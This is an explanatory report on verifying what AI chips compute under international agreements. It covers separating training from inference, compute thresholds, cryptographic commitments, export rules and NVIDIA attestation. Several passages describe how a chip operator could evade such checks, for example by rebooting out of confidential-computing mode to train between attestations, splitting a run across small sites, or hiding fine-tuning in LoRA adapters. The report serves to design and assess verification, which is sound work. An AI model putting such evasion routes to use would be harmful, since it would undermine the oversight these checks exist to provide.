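# Checking which AI model a chip is running, and whether chips are training a new one

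## What is being checked, and by whom

AI workload verification means finding out what a set of AI chips has been computing, on behalf of someone who has reason not to trust the owner's account. Governments have done comparable checks on missiles and nuclear material for decades, but checking AI chips is new, and most of the methods exist only as proposals or laboratory prototypes. This report covers checks for two kinds of rule, one that allows chips to run only approved models and one that forbids using them to train a new model.

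Suppose a company has a data center with 10,000 AI chips, and its government has promised a rival government that the chips only serve one approved model to users. The company says this is true, and the rival government wants to check. Visiting the data center would reveal little, because a rack of chips training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions, and the company will not let a foreign inspector take away a copy of the model to examine.

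In this case the company is the operator, the party that owns or runs the chips and has to show compliance (many papers say "prover"). The rival government is the verifier. In its declaration, the company states which workloads ran on which chips and when. A workload is any job that a chip runs. Some proposals put part of the verifier's equipment inside the chip. This on-chip verifier is hardware and firmware (the low-level software stored in a device) that records or restricts what the chip does and reports on it.

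The company's declaration contains two claims that need different evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, separates checking that declared uses are what the operator claims from checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the 10,000 chips, the verifier must establish that users' answers came from the approved model and must also establish, separately, that the chips had no capacity left over for another job. Baker and colleagues add that the operator may have a secret second data center, which no device in a declared chip can rule out. They consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which is about the scale of this case.

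### Who might be cheating

How hard it is to check a chip's work depends mostly on what the operator controls. A cooperative operator installs what the verifier asks for and opens its logs, so the remaining dangers are intruders and mistakes. Mistakes alone can spoil a check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives the example of inspectors who record what permitted work looks like but leave some of it out. The omitted work can later set off alarms even though nobody has cheated.

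A cloud customer rents chips in somebody else's building and controls only the software. It can run any code it likes and try to pass one job off as another, but it cannot open a server, replace the firmware or cut a cable. The verifier may also get help from the cloud company, which is on the premises. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a reporting scheme in which a developer gives notice before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company checks the notice before granting access to large amounts of computing power. Kimpson, who tried to recognize hidden training from the electric current that a chip draws, assumed an operator with roughly this much control, who can run any software but cannot touch the sensor. Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adjusts the disguise to evade it.

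A state that controls the whole facility can do all of that and much more. It owns the building, the power supply and the cables, it can put pressure on the staff, and it may get at the chips before anyone installs them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that to withstand such an operator, the hardware would have to detect and respond to tampering, several countries would have to audit it for secret backdoors, and someone would have to guard the supply chain as well as the data center. The state, in turn, has to worry that the verifier's device is there to steal the model, and both sides have to worry about the company that made the chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip checks. They expect that states could circumvent both on-chip checks and measuring devices outside the chip until research has made substantial progress. Experts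 disagree widely about how far off a usable system is, and the UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to impossibility.

The 10,000-chip case counts as a check on a state, even though a company runs the data center, because a government that wants to cheat can help the company do it. The distinction matters because a detection rate measured in an experiment holds for the operator the experimenters assumed, and may be a poor guide to how well the method works against a stronger one.

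### What the chips compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. The model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculation, and weights, which are billions of numbers that are combined with the input through multiplication and addition. Inference means running the model without changing its weights, and it has two stages.

During prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them in parallel using very large matrix multiplications, which keep its arithmetic units busy. It stores some intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. During decode, which follows, the chip generates the reply one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip can't generate a single user's tokens in parallel. At every step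 it fetches weights from memory and does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate tokens. Operators usually batch many users together so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them.

Training starts with much the same calculation as prefill. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The loss measures how far off these predictions were. For language models it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A *p* of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a *p* of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

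The backward pass then computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the model's last layer back to its first, which takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Next, the optimizer (the procedure that changes the weights) moves each weight a small step against its gradient. In the simplest version, the new weight is *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the gradient and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every weight, and these typically take up more memory than the weights.

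A model with a single weight, *w*, can illustrate the arithmetic. It predicts *w* times *x*, so with *w* = 2 and the input *x* = 3, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9, and its gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the optimizer moves *w* from 2 to 2.18, and the next prediction for the same input is 6.54, slightly closer to 9.

Large training runs use thousands of chips. Usually, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different data. Suppose a second chip has the same one-weight model and gets the input 1, with 5 as the right answer. Its gradient is −6. If each chip updated its copy using only its own gradient, the two copies would end up with different weights. So the chips exchange gradients before the update and take the average, here −12, and the weight in both copies becomes 2.12. In a real run, the exchange covers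 billions of numbers and, with standard methods, happens at every step.

Inference has no backward pass, optimizer update or exchange of gradients, and most methods for detecting training rely on at least one of these differences. A chip that only serves a fixed model keeps the same weights in memory over time, doesn't need the optimizer's running averages, and doesn't show the repeating power pattern of forward pass, backward pass and update. Kimpson counts a five-second stretch of recording as training if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. This definition also covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, because LoRA also needs a backward pass and an update.

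Other signs are less useful for telling training from inference. The forward pass in training is nearly the same calculation as prefill. Heavy traffic between neighboring chips isn't suspicious in itself, because operators often have to spread a large model over several chips just to run it, and those chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from inference, because the chips spend long stretches doing ordinary inference. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer then makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

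### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The operator of the 10,000 chips wants to keep its weights and its users' prompts private. Nearly every scheme for checking AI chips uses the same three cryptographic tools, which let a verifier make sure the operator doesn't swap in different data later, without the verifier having a copy of the original.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a file of weights that fills several hundred gigabytes. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one, and the only way to recover the data from a hash is to guess the data and hash each guess. If the verifier has the hash of the approved model, and a trustworthy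 device hashes the weights in a chip's memory, comparing the two hashes shows whether the weights are identical, bit for bit. A mismatch is less informative, because changing the last digit of one weight alters the hash as completely as loading a different model would.

A commitment is a hash that the operator hands over now to bind itself to data the verifier may inspect later. Suppose the operator keeps an hourly log of the work on each chip. Every midnight it adds a long random number to each hour's log, hashes the result and sends the 24 hashes to the verifier. The random number stops the verifier from guessing a log's contents and checking the guess against the hash. On Friday the verifier picks Tuesday, 3 p.m., and the operator has to produce that log and its random number. If the operator has edited the log since sending the hash, the two no longer match. The operator could still have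 written a false log on Tuesday, but it can't invent one after learning which hour the verifier will inspect.

More elaborate commitments let the operator prove things about data without revealing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a working example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and several partners. The operator commits to a model's weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A user downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment and receives, with each reply, a proof that the committed model produced it. Serving with these proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary serving. Each proof covers only one reply from one model, so it would help the rival government check the first of the company's two claims but would not show what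 the spare capacity is used for.

A digital signature shows which device a message came from and that nobody has altered the message since. The device holds a private key, and anyone may have the matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA signature scheme, the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. Suppose a chip writes a report whose hash is 4. The chip raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If the operator edits the report and its hash becomes 5, the check fails, and the operator cannot make a valid new signature without the private key. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. Attestation, in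 which a chip reports on its own state to a remote party, relies on signatures of this kind. They don't help if the operator has extracted the key from the chip or found a way to feed the chip false readings to sign.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the number at 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that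 AI may soon automate AI research, that the world may then need more time, and that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. Verification matters because of this competition. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies want the same rules for everyone and a way to verify that a slowdown is really happening.

A small group of engineers is already building some of the tools, as Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME in August in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is assembling a pilot system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips that copies network traffic and re-runs samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. None of this is ready to deploy, as David (in Somerville)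 (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. David, a self-described non-expert, thinks that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean switching data centers off, and that verification would let them switch back on. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that such tools might one day prove. One is that certain chips do only inference, another is that the model they serve is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations, and the third is that a training run follows agreed code and data. The company with the 10,000 chips is making the first two claims together.

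## Which rules can be turned into a test on a chip

A device has to identify a particular model's weights to support the claim that the 10,000 chips serve only that approved model. If the claim is that the chips do no training, the device has to recognize training calculations, whatever the model. Other rules limit the size of a training run, prescribe its code and data, or forbid certain uses of the results. A chip can provide almost no evidence of compliance with some of these rules.

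Only some rules about chips concern workloads. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts the checks on exported chips by whether the chips are in an authorized place, whether the company using them is legitimate, and whether anybody uses them for a prohibited purpose. All the rules in the table below belong to the last group, which the paper calls end-use.

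### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | What the verifier must observe | What one chip can record | What needs records from many chips | What no chip can record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: only listed models run | Which weights and code are in use | Hashes of the weights and code in its memory | Whether the parts on several chips make up a listed model, and whether every chip held one throughout | Whether the model deserves its place on the list; copies on undeclared chips |
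| Type of work: no training | Whether weights change | Backward passes, optimizer updates, changed weights | Whether inference on some chips feeds training on others | Whether somebody later trains a model on the outputs |
| Quantity: no run above a threshold | Total operations in a run | Its own operations and hours | The total, and which chips worked on the same run | Work on undeclared chips |
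| Process: training follows approved code and data | Code, data and successive versions of the weights | Hashes of the code it loads and the data it receives | Whether each version of the weights follows from the one before | How people chose the data; whether the approved method is safe |
| Purpose: no use for a forbidden end | What people want the results for | Inputs and outputs, if a filter may read them | Patterns in a customer's requests | Intentions, and what happens to the results later |

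Even an identity rule usually takes more than one chip to check. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, while an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Each chip holds only part of the model, so the verifier has to fit the parts together. The verifier may also have to make sure that no copy is running anywhere else. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that many policy goals depend on monitoring every running copy of a model. They suggest securing the data center so that the weights can't leave it, then monitoring it closely.

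A process rule comes closest to what a regulator would like to know: whether a developer is building a model responsibly. But somebody first has to decide which code and data are acceptable, and even if a chip confirmed that a run followed the approved method exactly, the method could still produce a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart would ideally tie permission to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. They settled on a limit on training compute as a stand-in because they think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss a safety-case rule in detail.

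Rules about purpose are the hardest to turn into a test. A vaccine company and a weapons program might ask the same model the same question about a virus, and the chip would do the same arithmetic for both. Scher and Thiergart mention filters that classify users' requests, similar to those AI companies already use against misuse. Such a filter might flag a suspicious question, but it would need access to what the customer typed and could only infer the purpose from that. Weapons add a political problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a workable scheme for data centers that combines purpose-built verification hardware with a jointly verified site for confidential computations, but it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons.

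### Why "this model ran" is easier to show than "nothing else ran"

A claim that something happened needs evidence about one occasion. To show that the approved model answered a certain question on Monday, the company can produce a record of that answer for the verifier to test. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Anthropic's FlashProve does this by attaching a proof to each reply.

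To show that nothing else happened, a company must account for every chip at every moment. Suppose a fault wipes one chip's log for Tuesday. The evidence about Monday's answer is unaffected, but the company can no longer show what that chip did on Tuesday. Valid records of the approved model running on other chips or at other times would not fill the gap.

How much a gap matters depends on the rule. Suppose the company's records leave 100 chips, or 1 percent of its capacity, unexplained. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in a large training run, 100 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is negligible against a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run. But researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have proposed a limit of 10²⁴. Their draft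 treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit any larger training run, and the unexplained chips could complete one in a year. If the rule forbids all training, even a gap of a few hours on a handful of chips is a problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls the two tasks verifying compliance and verifying comprehensiveness, which means checking that the declaration leaves nothing out. The proposed solutions it lists include secure execution modes in the chip, small added chips that monitor memory traffic, and tamper-proof enclosures.

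An on-chip verifier can more easily show that a chip didn't break a rule if it restricts what the chip runs instead of only recording it. Scher and Thiergart describe using a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which a chip runs only code that both sides have approved. If nobody can switch this mode off or get around it, the verifier can conclude that no other code ran on that chip while the mode was on. For chips without such a restriction, they fall back on what they call compute accounting, in which the operator explains how it used enough of its chip-hours that too few are left unexplained for a violation.

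Neither approach covers undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement for international AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. It acknowledges that this analysis doesn't establish the smallest facility that could be found, and that it has not looked closely enough at active concealment. At the rate above, a facility of 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, so inspectors would have to find it within that time, and they might never find a somewhat smaller one.

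### Counting a run of 10²⁶ operations

Thresholds for training compute count additions and multiplications, usually as floating-point operations (FLOP). At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly 40 percent of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to about 2.9 million chip-days. One chip would need nearly 8,000 years. With 30,000 chips working together, the run takes about 97 days.

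Suppose the verifier gets an accurate record from one of the 30,000 chips, showing 97 days of training and about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that spent the same 97 days in a group of only 300 would produce the same record, although that run would total 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the larger run's total. The chip's network traffic might not reveal the group's size either. In common methods for averaging gradients, each chip exchanges data directly with only a few others and doesn't need to keep a list of the whole group.

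To find the total, the verifier has to know which chips worked on the same run and add up their records. It also has to account for chips that broke down or joined halfway, and make sure the operator hasn't declared one large run as several small ones. If the run used chips in different data centers, the verifier needs records from every data center involved.

When the chips report only their hours, the verifier can still calculate an upper limit on the number of operations by assuming that every chip ran at its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For the example run, that limit is about 2.5 × 10²⁶. An operator who wanted to prove by this method alone that a run stayed below 10²⁶ could use only about 1.2 million chip-days, less than half of what a run of that size would take at ordinary efficiency. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with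 16-bit ones, so a rule that counts operations without specifying their precision gives different results for equally long runs on the same chips.

### Where training shades into inference

A rule against training seems best suited to a test on a chip, because backward passes and weight updates happen there. Several ordinary activities make it harder to define what counts as training.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small, specialized set of examples, and it can take very little computation. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which brings the total to roughly six. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight chips at the rate above could finish in less than four hours. Training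 a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 150,000 times as many operations. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would detect the training from scratch but not the fine-tuning.

That may be acceptable if the rule is meant to stop the development of more powerful models. It is less acceptable if the rule is meant to stop people from altering an approved model, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests. An identity rule covers this case better than a threshold because fine-tuned weights no longer match the hash on the list, so the verifier doesn't need to catch the training while it happens.

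Training is harder to detect from memory use when it uses LoRA, which trains only small sets of added weights called adapters. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a typical adapter might have about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. The optimizer's running averages shrink in proportion, so they no longer stand out in memory. LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged, so their hash still matches the approved model. An identity check therefore has to cover everything that contributes to the model's output, including any adapter.

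Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and learning from it takes about six, so generation may account for only a quarter of the arithmetic. But generation does arithmetic more slowly, and if it runs at a twentieth of training's speed, it takes up about 87 percent of the chips' time. The share is higher if the operator discards many answers without training on them.

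Operators can also split answer generation and learning between different chips. The generating chips do only inference and never perform a backward pass, but they regularly receive new weights from the learning chips. A record from a generating chip would show ordinary inference and weights that keep changing. Those changes are suspicious if the company has declared a fixed model, but harmless if it has permission to update its model often. The verifier needs records from both groups to tell which chips supplied the new weights and how.

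Generating training data for another model is inference. A company can have a large model write millions of worked solutions to math problems and then train a different model on them. The chips running the large model do the same work they would do for paying users, and the model's weights stay fixed. Telling the two uses apart requires tracing where the text goes, and the training might take place a year later in another country. A rule could count the generation as part of the later training run, but a test on the chip could not show at the time that the text would be used for training.

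The MIRI draft requires no approval for training runs below 10²² operations, which leaves room for many small research experiments. A run of that size takes about 290 chip-days, so the company's 10,000 chips could complete about 12,600 of them in a year. Their total of 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations would be more than a hundred times the most the draft allows in a single run, though no individual run would exceed that limit. The experiments wouldn't produce one large model, but researchers could learn from them how to train the next model with much less computing power. A chip could record that each experiment involved training, but its records wouldn't show whether the researchers were trying to make models more capable or easier to control, because both kinds of experiment use the same calculations. Scher and colleagues therefore add separate restrictions on AI research, which they would verify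 through interviews, whistleblowers and similar means.

### Whether the boundary still matters for governance

These cases support an argument that distinguishing training from inference is becoming less useful for governance. If a developer can improve its models by having existing ones generate answers and training data, more and more of the work behind a new model is inference. AI systems that carry out AI research would increase that share, because chips running only inference could produce the ideas for the next training run. Scher and colleagues also expect small training runs, at their 10²⁴ limit, to produce more capable models over time, perhaps much more capable, as algorithms and data improve. Scher and Thiergart's report focuses on pre-training (the large initial run that creates a model), but they accept that a future agreement may have to cover inference and later stages of training.

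At least one government has already written a rule that doesn't depend on whether chips are training a model or running one. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued export controls to restrict access to computing power on a scale that can be used for "training or running" advanced models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

Large training runs still differ physically from everything else chips do. Thousands of chips have to keep updating one set of weights for weeks or months. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of gradients at two bytes per number takes up 140 gigabytes, while a page of generated text takes a few kilobytes. Interconnect limits depend on this difference. Inference on the same number of chips can be divided among many small groups that work independently. Chips doing inference can produce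 data or research for a new model, but someone still has to run a training job to create it. If the verifier can stop that job, most of the earlier work is wasted.

This reply is convincing for a run on tens of thousands of chips in one place, but less so for the runs a determined cheat would choose. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, and they expect violators of a ban to work this way. Better algorithms would help violators because a smaller run might then be enough. The boundary is still worth measuring, since no other difference between the two kinds of work leaves as clear a trace on the chip. But a treaty that relied on it would need thresholds that the parties can lower, and would have to account for inference that feeds into training.

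### What a chip could check in existing and proposed rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Each chip could have recorded how many operations it performed, and a verifier with records from the whole run could have added them up. To apply the lower threshold, the verifier would also have needed to know what the data were. The order separately required reports on any computing cluster in a single data center with fast enough internal connections and a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. An inspector could have checked this by counting chips and cables, without knowing what the chips computed.

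The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which gives its developer additional duties. A run of that size would take about 29 days on the company's 10,000 chips. The Act's explanatory text includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total. Counting the work that goes into a model wherever it occurs makes sense as policy, but it makes the total harder to establish from chip records. Generating synthetic data appears in those records as ordinary inference, and it may have happened on another company's chips. A verifier would need the developer's account of where its data came from, and a way to check it.

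Both laws relied on developers to do the counting and report the result. The MIRI draft assumes that the parties won't trust each other's reports. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would prohibit a new run of that size.

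Under the draft's provisions on chip use, monitors first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Of the provisions discussed here, this type-of-work test is the best suited to an on-chip verifier. Scher and colleagues want the coalition behind the treaty to develop tamper-resistant devices for it, partly because finer control would permit more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. They don't expect to have these devices at the start, when inspectors would instead have continuing physical access to the chips.

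The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At the rate used above, 16 chips need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ in 18 days if they trained together efficiently. Workload records can't enforce this cap, because it applies to chips that have no verifier. Scher and colleagues would look for these chips by tracking the supply chain, monitoring power consumption and carrying out inspections.

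The American rule of November 2026 depends mostly on who the customer is. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop companies headquartered in China and other listed countries from training advanced models on advanced American chips rented in third countries. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives such companies access to a large amount of computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centers that are linked and operate as one.

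This unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 from TechCrunch. A customer with 750 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶. The threshold measures the capacity a customer can use, including chips left idle, while a workload record measures what the chips did.

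The other parts of the rule also depend on facts outside the chip. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers also need a license when somebody uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. A chip could record that it was training a model, but not for whom. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store. An on-chip verifier might be able to tell one of these from a large language model by its calculations, but it couldn't confirm that the use was commercial.

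The bureau expects to get its evidence from paperwork. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters have to obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them. Anyone who later switches chips already installed abroad to a restricted use needs authorization. A workload record could support such checks in a small way, for instance by showing that chips declared as running a recommender system had spent a month training a language model.

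An investigation already under way when the rule came out shows how officials check such things now. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. The Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for sales records, and its agents visited Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police and interviewed a businesswoman connected with the case, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. These methods can establish where chips are and who rents them, but they would reveal much less about which model the chips were running.

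Customer records would be a weak basis for an agreement between the United States and China, since each government would be relying on documents from the other's companies. A few days after the American rule took effect, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which they ask how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. On-chip verifiers would presumably fall mainly under infrastructure. The researchers do not claim that AI rules in general are verifiable. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that the two countries would need more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry, to find arrangements that both could accept.

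## How a chip measures itself and signs a report

A record from one of the company's 10,000 chips is of little use to the rival government unless the government can tell that a genuine chip produced it while running known software. The usual way to check this is attestation, which NVIDIA has offered on its AI chips since the H100 as part of a feature called confidential computing.

NVIDIA built confidential computing for customers who rent chips and don't trust the cloud company. The customer's program and data sit in a trusted execution environment, which is meant to stop the cloud company's staff and software from reading or altering them. Attestation lets the customer confirm that this protection is on before uploading anything valuable. In a check on the 10,000 chips, the party inside the protected environment is the one under suspicion, and an outsider needs the evidence. Many of attestation's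 shortcomings as a treaty tool come from this difference.

### An exchange, step by step

NVIDIA publishes few details of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed it for the H100 from patents, driver code and messages they intercepted between the software and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key, and only a security processor inside the chip can use it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.

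Each time the chip starts, it goes through secure boot. Code in permanent memory checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next piece the same way, and so on until the chip is ready. So the operator can't simply install its own firmware to misreport what the chip does.

The chip also measures what it loads by hashing each component and keeping the results. Secure boot alone might accept an old firmware version with a known security hole, because NVIDIA's signature on it is still valid, but the measurements show which version is running. The chip then combines its factory secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, so that different firmware leads to a different key.

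The verifier then sends the chip a nonce, a random number never used before. The chip puts the nonce into a report together with 64 measurement records and signs the report with the attestation key. Without the nonce, the company could save a valid report on Monday, load different software, and send Monday's report again on Friday.

To check the reply, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key back to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and checks with NVIDIA that none has been revoked. It also checks the signature and the nonce. It then downloads the hashes that NVIDIA has signed as correct for the driver version named in the report, such as 550.90.07, and compares them with the hashes in the report. A single mismatch means the chip isn't in the expected state. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results the check returns, has separate entries for whether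 the measurements match and whether the nonce matches.

NVIDIA runs an online service that carries out these checks and returns a signed verdict. A cloud customer may find that convenient, but a rival government would want to do the checking itself. It would still depend on NVIDIA for the certificates and the expected hashes.

The chip's report also leaves out the program that sends the chip its work. That program runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server, inside a protected virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software. The CPU must sign a second report measuring the virtual machine's software at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks the two reports together. Intel, which makes one of the supported CPUs, uses two independent verifiers, its own service for the CPU and NVIDIA's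 for the AI chip.

### What a valid report proves

When both reports pass, the rival government knows that a particular NVIDIA chip answered its challenge and was running firmware that NVIDIA recognizes. It also knows which software the virtual machine started with and can compare that software's hash with an agreed list, but it doesn't know what the software went on to compute.

How much the government can infer from the measurements depends on the software. If the virtual machine contains PyTorch, a standard toolkit for both training and running models, the company could answer users' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon without changing the measurements. The report rules out much more if the virtual machine instead contains a sealed program that can load only listed weights and has no code for a backward pass. This holds only if the government has studied the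 program and nobody can inject other code into it. Gu and colleagues' survey of known weaknesses in NVIDIA's chips includes code injection.

Software can extend the evidence to code and data loaded after launch. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a method from the company EQTY Lab. Keys in the CPU and the AI chip sign both a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. But Petrie and Aarne point out that this only makes the records hard to falsify. The developer can still run other software that keeps no records.

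A chip could return valid reports at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. even if, in between, the company restarted it without confidential computing, trained for six hours, and switched back. Gu and colleagues found that the chip must reset before a change of mode takes effect, so including a tamper-proof count of resets in each signed report would expose the interruption. More frequent challenges would also leave less time for cheating.

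Each report covers only one chip. Ten thousand valid reports show that the declared chips exist and were in the right state when they answered, but not how they were working together or what undeclared chips were doing.

### What current NVIDIA hardware can attest

On the H100, attestation works best for one chip at a time. Gu and colleagues could test only a single chip because their eight-chip server didn't support confidential computing across several. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between neighboring chips, so protected data has to take a slower route through the CPU. Hopper, the H100's generation, also has a mode that assigns all the connected chips in a server to one customer and treats the links between them as private. These limits affect the company's case because a large model has to be spread over several H100s.

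Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink and protect a group of chips together. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who work at the confidential-computing software company Phala, tested this on a server with eight B300 chips. They ran work on a protected pair of chips and moved data between them at 510 gigabytes a second. A group of four started up correctly, but Yin and Wang did not run work on it. A software fault on the host prevented the corresponding test with eight.

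They also found that the customer could verify the virtual machine, each chip's report, and the connections visible from inside the virtual machine, but not the program that configures the switch between the chips or the routing tables that determine where the data can go. Whoever runs the server controls both. A cloud customer therefore has to trust the cloud company on one more point. The rival government, however, is checking the same people who control the switch, and it needs to know how the chips are connected to tell one large training run from many small jobs.

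Sources disagree about whether Blackwell chips encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that they do, but Yin and Wang, drawing on Gu and colleagues' analysis, describe a firewall that blocks outside access to unencrypted contents. Software on the server can't read the protected memory in either case. The difference matters if an operator opens the chip package, an attack that Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA's design isn't meant to withstand.

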